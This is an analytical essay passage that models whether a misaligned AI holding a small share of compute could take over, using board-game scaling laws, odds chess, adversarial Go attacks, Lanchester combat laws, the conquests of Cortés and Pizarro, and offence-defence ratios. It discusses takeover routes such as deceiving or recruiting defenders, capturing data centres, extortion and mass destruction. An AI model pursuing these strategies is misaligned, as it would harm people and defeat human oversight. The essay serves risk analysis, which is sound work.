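Researchers can measure m by giving two AI systems different amounts of compute, having them play a board game against each other, and counting the wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved versions of each model at different stages of training and had every pair of versions play 1,024 games.

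When play was better than random but not yet perfect, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. Jones noticed that a simple model gives the same result, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. In general, a player with x draws beats a player with y draws with probability x/(x + y), which is the ratio form at m = 1.

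Jia and colleagues describe the same mathematics in an economic model of innovation, where firms pay for experiments and the firm with the best idea wins. Under this model, a larger Hex program would have more strategies to choose from but wouldn't be better at using each one. Jones cautioned that the match might be a coincidence.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, connected such results to the ratio form more precisely. Chess players and game researchers measure strength with Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. So if ten times the compute adds c points to a program's rating, m is c/400. Jones found that each tenfold increase added about 500 points. From his data, Neumann and Gros calculated an m of roughly 1.3, somewhat steeper than his rule of two thirds. In their own experiments with Connect Four and Pentago,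 another game about making lines, m was 0.55.

| | m | Score with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 99 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 93% |
| Random-number model | 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% | 99.7% |

If the formulas hold at 99 to 1, the weaker program would score about 7% in Connect Four and 0.25% in Hex. That is roughly a thirtyfold difference, though both are simple board games and the programs learned in much the same way. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that the games themselves or the shape of the neural networks might be responsible. If we can't predict m for Connect Four, we should be very cautious about choosing a value for a conflict between AI systems.

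Strength in these games has a limit. In Connect Four, it rose steadily with compute until the programs approached perfect play, after which more compute added nothing. A follower could then catch up completely. But the compute needed for perfect play rises quickly as a game becomes more complicated. Jones found that perfect play in Hex required seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. If that pattern continued, a 19×19 board would require about 280 million times as much as a 9×9 board. Conflicts between states or AI systems are far more complicated than Hex, so the limit set by perfect play is probably too high to protect defenders. Luck and unpredictability might set a lower one.

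Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have shown that a program had reached some key insight, but he found none. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable system will find a decisive method its rivals can't reach, though Jones warned that the smooth progress might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

A side can become less effective as it gains resources. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that the largest programs for Checkers and Oware, an African board game, played worse than slightly smaller ones. In both games, a comparatively small set of late positions comes up often. The largest programs learned these positions better but learned early positions, which mattered more, less well. The Oware programs had not reached perfect play, since different training settings produced stronger ones.

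Research on the board game Hex gives one rough measure of how extra training might give a small side a high q. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. At that rate, a program trained with about 50 times as much compute would need only 1/99 of the computation to play equally well, which is a q of 99. The misaligned AI couldn't do that much training with 1% of the world's compute, but it might steal a model that someone else had trained. The owner would still have the model, so the theft would give the AI an advantage only over defenders without access to a similar one.

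### Chess with missing pieces

In all these experiments the players start with equal positions and differ in compute. Odds chess is closer to a conflict between a skilful small side and a less skilful large one, because the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has special versions for odds games. The project's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an early success in 2024, when Leela started without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses.

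Later opponents were stronger or had more material. Kaufman (2025) reports Leela's three matches against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Two reports come from the engine's own site: *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a public contest with a $300 prize.

| Leela gave up | Opponent | Speed | Result |
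|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Nakamura | blitz (a few minutes each) | Leela won 14–2 |
| a rook | Nakamura | blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| a queen | Nakamura | bullet (faster still) | drawn match |
| a rook | 17 players, up to international master | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| a queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | blitz | Xiong won 20–14 |

Only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and nobody else got even an equal score.

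To compare this with the example world, we can count material by the traditional values, with a queen worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Each side normally starts with 39 points, so a player without a rook has 34. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that an average international master would have an even chance in a slow game if Leela started without a rook. Leela's q against such a player is therefore 39/34, or about 1.15. Even giving up a queen makes the ratio only 1.3. The traditional values are more accurate late in the game than at the start, but no reasonable count would bring these ratios near 60.

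The results are still impressive, because material is usually decisive in chess. Suppose that two equally skilled players met and the one with an extra rook won 99% of the games. The ratio form would then need an m of about 33. With that m, skill worth 15% more material would turn odds of 99 to 1 against a player into an even match. Odds chess therefore supports the claim that skill can overcome a position that looks hopeless, but it doesn't show skill overcoming a very large resource ratio.

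The stronger player's advantage shrinks considerably when its opponents have more time to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games, where it still played at blitz speed while its opponents thought for much longer. AI defenders on similar hardware would not be short of thinking time the way blitz players are.

Leela also avoids exchanging pieces when it is behind. Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, explains that trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. The gap is one point in both cases, but an equal exchange makes the ratio worse. His reasoning fits the ratio form, and a small attacker in other conflicts would have the same reason to avoid fights in which both sides lose equal amounts.

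Some of Leela's success depends on human mistakes. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how it avoids exchanges and steers games into unusual positions, playing objectively worse moves because people handle the resulting positions badly. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish some of these moves. Kaufman thinks avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, but he agrees that the special versions probably have a smaller advantage against traditional engines. In the slow rook-odds games, no human won with a computer-measured accuracy below 97%, and some lost with as much as 92%. Defenders who could consult an engine would reach 97% much more easily.

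### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs in the world. The program played Go badly in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

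No single rating can describe such a result. Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Jones points out that this fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every move beats one move and loses to another. The value of q has the same limitation, because it can depend on which two systems meet and how well each has studied the other.

The Go result gives defenders some hope that a weaker AI, or even a person, could beat a misaligned superintelligence by finding a flaw in it. But finding the flaw in KataGo took training against KataGo itself. Defenders might have an older copy of the misaligned AI to practise on, or nothing. The attacker could probably practise on any system sold to the public. If most defenders relied on similar systems, one attack might work against all of them, as it did in Go.

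Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks. Go should be one of the easier places to remove a flaw, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play against itself as often as its owner likes. An AI that controls weapons or guards computer networks would be much harder to practise with safely.

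### How games can mislead

Some features of these games exaggerate the value of skill. A chess player moves one piece at a time, so a player with more pieces can't use them all at once, whereas defenders with 60 times the attacker's compute could search 60 times as many networks for intruders simultaneously. Chess and Go players also see the whole board, and chess and Go programs have practised on a huge number of complete games. A misaligned AI would have to plan around secrets it didn't know, and it could not rehearse a takeover under real conditions.

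Other features of chess make skill look less valuable than it might be in a real conflict. A captured chess piece leaves the board, but an attacker who takes over a data centre can use it. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is closer to this because a captured piece joins the player who captured it, so a single successful move can change both sides' resources. A chess engine also cannot add a new piece to the game, whereas an AI in a real conflict might invent a weapon that its opponents had not prepared for.

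## What force ratios have decided in wars

Unlike a chess player, a general can use many units at once, so wars are a more direct test of how much numbers matter. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for a battle in which two armies wear each other down. The equations lead to two laws that differ widely on how good a small force must be to beat a large one.

### Lanchester's two laws

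MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the square law from a pair of rate equations. Suppose a red army of R soldiers fights a green army of G soldiers, and everyone can aim at any enemy. If each red soldier puts r enemies out of action per hour and each green soldier puts out g, the armies shrink at the rates

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Each army's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how well they shoot. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives

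rR dR = gG dG.

Integrating both sides then gives

rR² − gG² = constant.

If the constant is positive when the battle starts, it stays positive, so R can't reach zero and red wins. An army's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number.

Suppose 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality. The difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes is 3,000,000, so when the smaller army has nobody left, the larger one still has √3,000,000, or about 1,730 soldiers, having lost only about 270.

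Under the linear law, fighting strength is effectiveness multiplied by the number of soldiers, rather than by the number squared. The same battle would leave 1,000 survivors. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes this as a series of one-on-one duels, in which the extra soldiers wait their turn. The linear law also covers artillery that fires blindly into an area. Each shell is more likely to hit someone in the larger army because its soldiers are more crowded, and this cancels that army's advantage in guns.

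The table shows how much more effective each unit of the smaller side has to be for an even fight.

| Smaller side outnumbered by | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 60 to 1 | 60 times | 3,600 times |
| 99 to 1 | 99 times | 9,801 times |

If the defenders all fight at once, as the square law assumes, the misaligned AI's position in the example world would be nearly hopeless. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many soldiers as green, but each green soldier is three times as effective. Red wins if everyone fights together. If green can split red into two halves and fight them one after the other, green wins with almost 60% of its army left.

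Under the square law, splitting an army into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by N, so defenders who don't act together lose the whole benefit of the law. If 99 defenders with one unit each met the misaligned AI separately, the AI would have to be 99 times as effective as each of them, rather than the 9,801 times it would need if they fought together.

Hiding has a similar effect. MacKay notes that tanks concealed at the edge of a wood can aim at an enemy that has to fire back blindly. An AI whose copies looked like ordinary customers' programs would put defenders in a similar position, because they would have to search a huge number of computers to find each copy. MacKay also considers a small, very effective force facing a huge one. The small force has targets everywhere, while its enemies can't all reach it, so the linear law may describe the fight better,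 at least in the early stages.

### How well the laws fit real battles

Researchers have applied Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the war in Ukraine. MacKay concludes that neither of Lanchester's laws fits such battles well. He isn't surprised, because the laws describe constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody can keep accurate records in those conditions. Battles with good records tend to be a series of small, separate engagements.

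Analysts have also tried replacing the square with the exponent that best fits the data. MacKay reports that Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7. A side outnumbered 10 to 1 would then need to be only five times as effective, and one outnumbered 99 to 1 about 25 times. But MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting a particular battle, because the best exponent varies so much between battles and between ways of counting soldiers and weapons.

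The square law also implies that an attacker can lose fewer soldiers by bringing more. Against 1,000 defenders, an army of 4,000 should lose about 130 soldiers, about half as many as an army of 2,000 would. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* reports the opposite pattern in historical battles, where attackers who bring more soldiers suffer more casualties.

### The three-to-one rule

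Military planners have long used a simpler rule, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to succeed against a prepared position. If the square law holds and the sides are evenly matched at 3 to 1, each defending unit must be nine times as effective as each attacking unit. Davis (1995) used this connection in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* to work out where the rule might apply.

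Davis found that even if the 3-to-1 rule holds at the point of attack, an attacker usually needs only about 1.5 to 1 across the whole theatre, because it can choose where to concentrate. If a defender puts 10 units on each of 10 roads, an attacker with 150 units can send 30 down each of two roads and use the other 90 to keep the defenders on the remaining eight roads busy. Davis adds that concentration achieves less against an enemy that can break off, gather its forces and fight again elsewhere. In mobile fighting where the defender has no particular advantage, he puts the break-even ratio for the theatre at 0.8 or 0.9 to 1.

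The rule mattered a great deal in the 1980s, when NATO expected to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet-led forces. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used it to argue that the Soviet Union could not win quickly. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, thought a fixed ratio was unsuitable and proposed a model that tracked losses and movement over the course of a battle. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts how Epstein cited battle data from the historian Trevor Dupuy and Mearsheimer questioned the data. Dupuy defended his work in 1989, and the journal *International Security* then ended the exchange. The war never happened, so nobody could test either prediction.

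People state the 3-to-1 rule in incompatible ways. The Dupuy Institute found versions in which an attacker with a 3-to-1 force ratio loses three times as many soldiers as the defender, the same number, or a third as many. In a US Army manual's version, the defender has a 50% chance of winning at that ratio.

The Dupuy Institute tested the manual's version against two collections of battles. *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) covers mostly single-day field battles. A companion article on the Institute's division-level database (2019) covers modern engagements from 1904 to 1991. The table uses the version of the modern data that excludes attacks of limited scope, and it merges some of the Institute's categories.

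| Attacker's strength for each unit of the defender's | Attackers won, 1600–1900 | Attackers won, 1904–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.5 | 54% of 13 | 20% of 10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 54% of 81 | 52% of 62 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% of 71 | 62% of 133 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% of 38 | 66% of 108 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 50% of 16 | 80% of 49 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 57% of 7 | 83% of 48 |
| 3 to 4 | 71% of 7 | 72% of 69 |
| 4 to 6 | 75% of 4 | 73% of 55 |
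| over 6 | 67% of 6 | 94% of 36 |

Attackers did much better than the manual predicts. Numbers hardly seem to matter in the older battles but clearly do in the modern ones, though modern attackers with four to six times the defender's strength still lost more than a quarter of the time. In the ratio form of the contest success function, that result corresponds to an m of only about 0.6, close to the value for Connect Four.

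We should be careful with such estimates because generals choose when to attack. An outnumbered army usually attacks only if it has some other advantage, such as better training, a better position or surprise. The Dupuy Institute gives this as one reason outnumbered attackers succeeded before 1900. Most of the weak armies that would have lost did not attack, so they are not in the table.

A misaligned AI could also choose when to attack, so if it did attack, its chance of winning might be much higher than we would expect from its share of compute. But choosing when to attack has not helped governments much. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started the war won 55% of 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991, but only 43% of the 47 since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945.

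Most of these battles were also between fairly equal forces, and the example world's ratios of 60 to 1 and 99 to 1 are far outside the usual range. The modern collection has only two engagements with odds between 56 and 110 to 1. The larger side won both, but it was also the attacker in both.

### How armies use what they have

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle gives a more general reason to doubt force ratios. He argues that the standard measures of a state's military capability predict victory no better than a coin flip. He attributes much of the outcome of battle to "force employment", meaning how an army uses its soldiers and weapons. Modern weapons kill exposed troops very quickly, so an army that disperses, uses cover and coordinates its fire with its movement can survive against one that has more equipment but fights in the open. In Lanchester's terms,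 good cover prevents the enemy from aiming its fire, so the enemy's strength no longer grows with the square of its numbers.

Numbers still matter in Biddle's account. A review of the book, also called *Military Power* (2005), says he gives force employment as big a role as the size of the forces and the quality of their technology. His finding is also compatible with the modern battles in the table, because the forces a country brings to a battlefield may predict the outcome better than its total wealth and army size, which may predict little.

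Michael Beckley, another political scientist, compared 381 battles fought since 1900. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that the best single predictor of victory was a country's income per head. Wealth does help predict victory, then, but as a sign of the quality of each soldier and weapon rather than their number. For a conflict between AI systems, this would be a reason to pay more attention to q, the value of each unit of the attacker's resources, than to shares of compute.

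Force employment is hard to measure before a war. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that, by Biddle's own account, predictions based on it have also had a poor record. If analysts can't reliably tell which human army will fight better, they will probably find it even harder to judge an AI that has never fought.

### Mexico and Peru

Kokotajlo thinks people put too much weight on total resources. His 2020 article for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, disputes the claim that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His counterexamples are small groups of Europeans who conquered much larger societies within a few years.

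Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. The governor then sent a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of Tenochtitlán rebelled and drove him out with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 and took the city.

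Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in Peru in 1532 with only 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons are enough to explain these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them well and left. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades. He concludes that an AI might take over with abilities better than its opponents', but not enormously better.

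The most common objection is that disease was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, cited historians who hold that smallpox and other diseases from Europe destroyed American societies. He quoted an estimate that smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He added that Africans' immunity to the same diseases delayed the European conquest of most of Africa until the late 19th century.

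Kokotajlo first accepted that the conquests might show only what is possible in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three histories. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argues that a society that began 10,000 times stronger than the invaders would still have a huge advantage after losing 90% of its strength. The second argument is weaker, because an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders can weaken a society by more than the share of people it kills. When Cortés returned to Tenochtitlán, he found that the Aztec chain of command had collapsed.

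Disease explains more of the Spanish victory in Peru than in Mexico. It had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage, and it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

Cortés's indigenous allies are a better objection to the idea that a few hundred men defeated an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlán in 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000. To match 80,000 warriors without allies, each of Cortés's original 500 men would have needed to be 160 times as effective as an opponent under the linear law, and 25,600 times as effective under the square law. With his allies, he may have had as many soldiers as the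 Aztecs.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* drew on the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Many peoples in Mexico were hostile to each other and looked for allies against the strongest local power. Tlaxcala, a city that resented the Aztecs, saw Cortés as a useful recruit. After the conquest, the Spaniards left most local elites and tribute systems in place, partly because they didn't speak the languages.

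Kokotajlo largely agrees about the allies and thinks they strengthen his case. In the same talk, he describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings in allies for the next battle. One participant compared this to an epidemic. Once the conqueror's advantage passes a threshold, the size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to recruit than on how large the advantage was.

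The conquests therefore support the claims that a small force can win and that it wins by recruiting from the other side. Robert Clive did the same in Bengal in 1757, when he persuaded the commander of the ruler's army to change sides at the Battle of Plassey. Neither Clive nor Cortés was a dominant actor when he started. Each would have lost to all his opponents combined, but won because they never united.

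However, we can't tell from three victories how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and Cortés was nearly destroyed several times.

### From human armies to AI

The advantage of recruiting carries over most directly to conflicts with AI. If the misaligned AI in the example world persuaded or deceived the owners of half the other 99% into helping it, it would have about even odds even if it were no more skilful than the defenders. It could negotiate with thousands of companies and governments at once, in their own languages, whereas Cortés depended on interpreters. It could also capture data centres instead of recruiting their owners. A captured data centre would run the AI's copies for as long as the AI controlled it, while Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies had their own aims and could have left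 him.

Divided defenders would be as useful to an AI as they were to Cortés. His allies helped him because they feared the Aztecs more than the Spaniards, and learned too late that the Spaniards would break their treaties and rule them too. A government that feared a rival state more than an escaped AI could make the same mistake. AI advisers could warn the government, but this would help only if they were loyal and it listened to them.

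The size of the skill gap in these wars isn't a guide to how large an AI's advantage would be. Everyone in them was human, so the difference in ability between the sides had a limit, and the losing side could learn. Manco Inca, for example, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements. A superintelligence might have a much larger advantage over unaided people than Cortés had over his opponents, but a smaller one over defenders with AI nearly as capable as it is.

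Armies also lose soldiers permanently, which is the basis of Lanchester's equations. An AI that loses a copy can start another if it still has the hardware, so a defender could delete thousands of copies without weakening it. To compare such a conflict with Lanchester's battles, we would have to count the computers and people each side controls, not the copies it has destroyed.

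## Whether attack is cheaper than defence

An attack can cost far less than the defence against it. In 1982, someone in the Chicago area put cyanide into a few bottles of the painkiller Tylenol and killed seven people. The manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost more than $100 million. Drug companies then started sealing their bottles so that customers could see whether anyone had opened them, a much cheaper way to prevent the same crime. The offence-defence ratio (the defensive effort needed per unit of attack) was very high at first and fell once companies adopted a better defence.

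In the example world, the developers' systems need help to contain the misaligned AI if the ratio is above 60. Above 99, the defenders would fail even if they used all the world's remaining compute.

There is no single ratio to compare with these numbers. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* illustrates this with three imaginary countries, one on a plain, one in the mountains and one with long coasts. The resources needed to invade, and to stop the invasion, depend on which country invades which. The ratio probably varies even more between methods of attack. By the three-to-one rule, one soldier in a prepared position offsets three attackers, a ratio of a third. For an engineered disease, some people think the ratio is over 100. An attacker that can choose its method will look for the highest ratio, so an average over all methods would make the defenders look safer than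 they are.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make nuclear bombs at home from common materials. Real bombs need materials that are very hard to get, but physicists didn't know that until they had done the research.

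Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use a destructive technology if they had it. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

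In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak rejects the hypothesis because he expects loyal AI to find such dangers first and governments to act as firmly as they did with COVID-19 restrictions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that those restrictions worked only because the disease wasn't deadlier. They also cost far more than creating such a pandemic would, and used up political support that governments may need next time.

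Barak and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. A world in which loyal superintelligences constantly look for dangerous activity, and governments can confine whole populations, has largely left the semi-anarchic condition, so Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't predict devastation there. Barak's argument that the last survivors would be extremely hard to kill isn't relevant to the hypothesis either, since killing 15% of the population would count as devastation. The remaining dispute is over how much surveillance people would need to accept, and whether they would accept it before a disaster.

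The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) takes the hypothesis further in *ASI existential risk*. He calls a cheap, easily made technology that could kill more than 90% of people a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but he expects superintelligence to speed up the search, because a deep understanding of nature helps people destroy as well as build. He thinks the danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, so we would still face it even if no AI ever disobeyed its owner. Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but he cites an experiment in which researchers largely undid such training in an open model for a few hundred dollars.

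Nielsen's example of people who would use such a recipe is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian he cites, police found enough nerve agent to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The gap suggests that possessing a weapon is much easier than using it well. Aum seems to have had money, people and materials but lacked competence, which Nielsen fears AI will supply. This makes the cult a possible counterexample to Barak's view that a lack of intelligence is probably not holding attackers back.

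Nielsen agrees that societies usually cope with new technology by fixing problems as they appear, and says there are thousands of successes for each failure like leaded petrol. He expects this to stop working if capabilities grow faster than institutions can adapt. As a precedent, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who despite his military experience told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But the bomb surprised Leahy more than the physicists building it. If defenders run the most advanced research, as Barak expects, they are also less likely to be surprised by new capabilities.

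### Fifty attackers and five thousand defenders

A critic in the discussion of Barak's Windows on Theory essay tried to estimate the ratio. He is apparently Ryan Greenblatt, since Barak and another commenter both use that name when they refer to the exchange. He imagined about 50 expert biologists with ten years, plenty of money and the aim of doing as much damage as possible. He thought they could in principle create mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Natural immune defences might not recognize these bacteria. He expected them to kill most people, with a substantial chance of killing over 95%, unless someone stopped the group first, which intelligence agencies might find easy if they tried.

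Barak said that he was no expert in biology but that the ratio could not be infinite. If 50 experts were trying to cause harm and the equivalent of 5,000 were trying to foresee and prevent it, he thought the defenders would have "a good shot". He added that a government could keep people at home for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while the experts worked on a solution.

The critic agreed that the ratio was finite but guessed that preventing the deaths of more than 30% of people would plausibly take more than 5,000 experts, which would put the ratio above 100. Medicines might keep people alive for a while, but the organism could also kill most large plants and destroy agriculture. Staying at home wouldn't help with that and might make things worse.

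If defence took 100 times as much compute as attack, that would be enough to change the outcome in the example world. The misaligned AI has 1% of the world's compute, so defending against it would take 100%, and everyone else has only 99%.

These numbers are guesses by people who work on AI. Another participant in the discussion thought the organism would be too hard to make and that people could eventually counter it. Biologists also disagree. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that such bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. In the University of Utah's *Mirror life*, a scientist who co-wrote the warning stresses that there is no imminent risk, because nobody has built anything nearly as complex as a whole bacterial cell. The scientist also stresses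 that they can't yet estimate the danger with any confidence.

The warning is some evidence for Barak's view that the right people can discover a danger first. Nielsen notes that several of the scientists who published it had been working towards parts of mirror life, and gave up that work. But they protected the world by choosing not to build something. This kind of defence takes almost no resources, but it works only if everyone who could build the organism, including any AI, is willing to hold back.

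### How much destruction a takeover needs

Barak's other argument was that the ratio rises or falls with the amount of damage. He guessed that killing 99% of people would be ten times as hard as killing 90%, or harder. The critic thought it would be about twice as hard. The difference matters a great deal at the extreme. To go from killing 90% to killing 99.95%, an attacker has to reduce the number of survivors by a factor of 200. If Barak's rule held all the way, this would take 200 times the effort. If the critic's did, it would take about five times. (Neither of them claimed that his rule held so far, and the critic expected the rate to change along the way.)

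The figure of 99.95% comes from the critic's argument that once few enough people remain, an attacker with only a small fraction of the world's resources could outgrow them economically. Suppose an AI has 0.1% of the world's resources and everyone else has 99.9%. If it destroys 99.95% of what the others have, they are left with

99.9% × 0.0005 = 0.04995%

of the original total. The AI still has 0.1%, so it is now about twice as strong as all the survivors together. If it can also grow faster than they can, its lead will widen.

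In general, if the attacker starts with a share a and destroys a fraction f of everyone else's resources, the ratio of its resources to theirs becomes

a / ((1 − a)(1 − f)).

The sides are equal when f = (1 − 2a)/(1 − a).

| Attacker's initial share | Destruction that makes the sides equal | Ratio after destroying 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 100 to 1 against the attacker |
| 1% | 99% | 10 to 1 against the attacker |
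| 40% | 33% | 7 to 1 for the attacker |

A misaligned AI with 1% of the resources would therefore need to destroy almost all the other resources to draw level, but one that had already captured the commercial 39% would need to destroy only a third of the rest. Guarding ordinary data centres against intruders would do more to prevent this kind of victory than their share of compute suggests.

The calculation assumes that the attack leaves the AI's own resources intact, so the AI would first need robots that could run its power stations. Even then, an AI twice as strong as its opponents would have only a two-thirds chance of winning an immediate fight under the simplest contest success function, so waiting and growing would be safer.

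Aaron Scher, who commented on the same essay, agrees that killing everyone would be very difficult with current technology, but thinks a takeover wouldn't require it. He expects that an AI able to make credible threats against a fairly small number of people could extort control from them, because people care so much about their own lives and their families. Such threats are less effective against an AI that can restore itself from a copy.

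### Many dangerous technologies at once

Scher's main objection to Barak is that defenders must deal with every dangerous technology, while one failure is enough for disaster. He expects superintelligence to produce about a century's worth of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal inventions. If defenders have a 90% chance of containing each of ten such inventions, and the chances are independent, the probability that they contain all ten is

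0.9^10 = 0.35.

They would need about a 99% chance of containing each one to have a 90% chance of containing all ten. Barak replied that Scher seemed to be assuming an infinite offence-defence ratio. Scher answered that a finite ratio could still be far too high for the defenders of the time. Nobody could have stopped an asteroid heading for the earth in 1825, although stopping one is possible in principle.

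The result depends heavily on the assumption that each technology is contained independently of the others. If there is instead a 90% chance that defenders are competent enough to contain every technology and a 10% chance that they can contain none, each technology still has a 90% chance of containment, but so do all ten together. The truth is probably in between. If defenders are equally likely to be good (a 99% chance of containing each technology) or mediocre (81%), the average chance per technology is still 90%, and the chance of containing all ten is 51%.

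Whether different technologies are contained probably does depend on common causes, such as whether the defenders' AI is loyal and whether governments listen to it. But containing one technology can also make another harder to contain, because defenders with a fixed budget may neglect one danger to deal with another. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, so ten technologies that each have a 10% chance of not being contained always produce exactly one disaster.

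Scher claims only partial independence in a related argument. He calculates that if three AI projects each have a 33% chance of being hacked, there is a 70% chance that at least one is hacked, compared with 50% for one larger project that attracts more attackers. His numbers are invented, but they illustrate why he prefers fewer, better guarded projects to the multipolar world that Barak wants.

The figure of 35% also assumes that someone tries all ten technologies or finds the one with the weakest defence. An attacker that picked one at random would fail 90% of the time. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity* considers whether attackers switch when defenders block their first choice. Many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme seem to have specialized in a single microbe, so a new vaccine might have led them to look for ways around it rather than switch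 diseases. An AI would not be specialized in this way and could compare all ten options, so the pessimistic figure of 35% is more realistic for AI than for human attackers.

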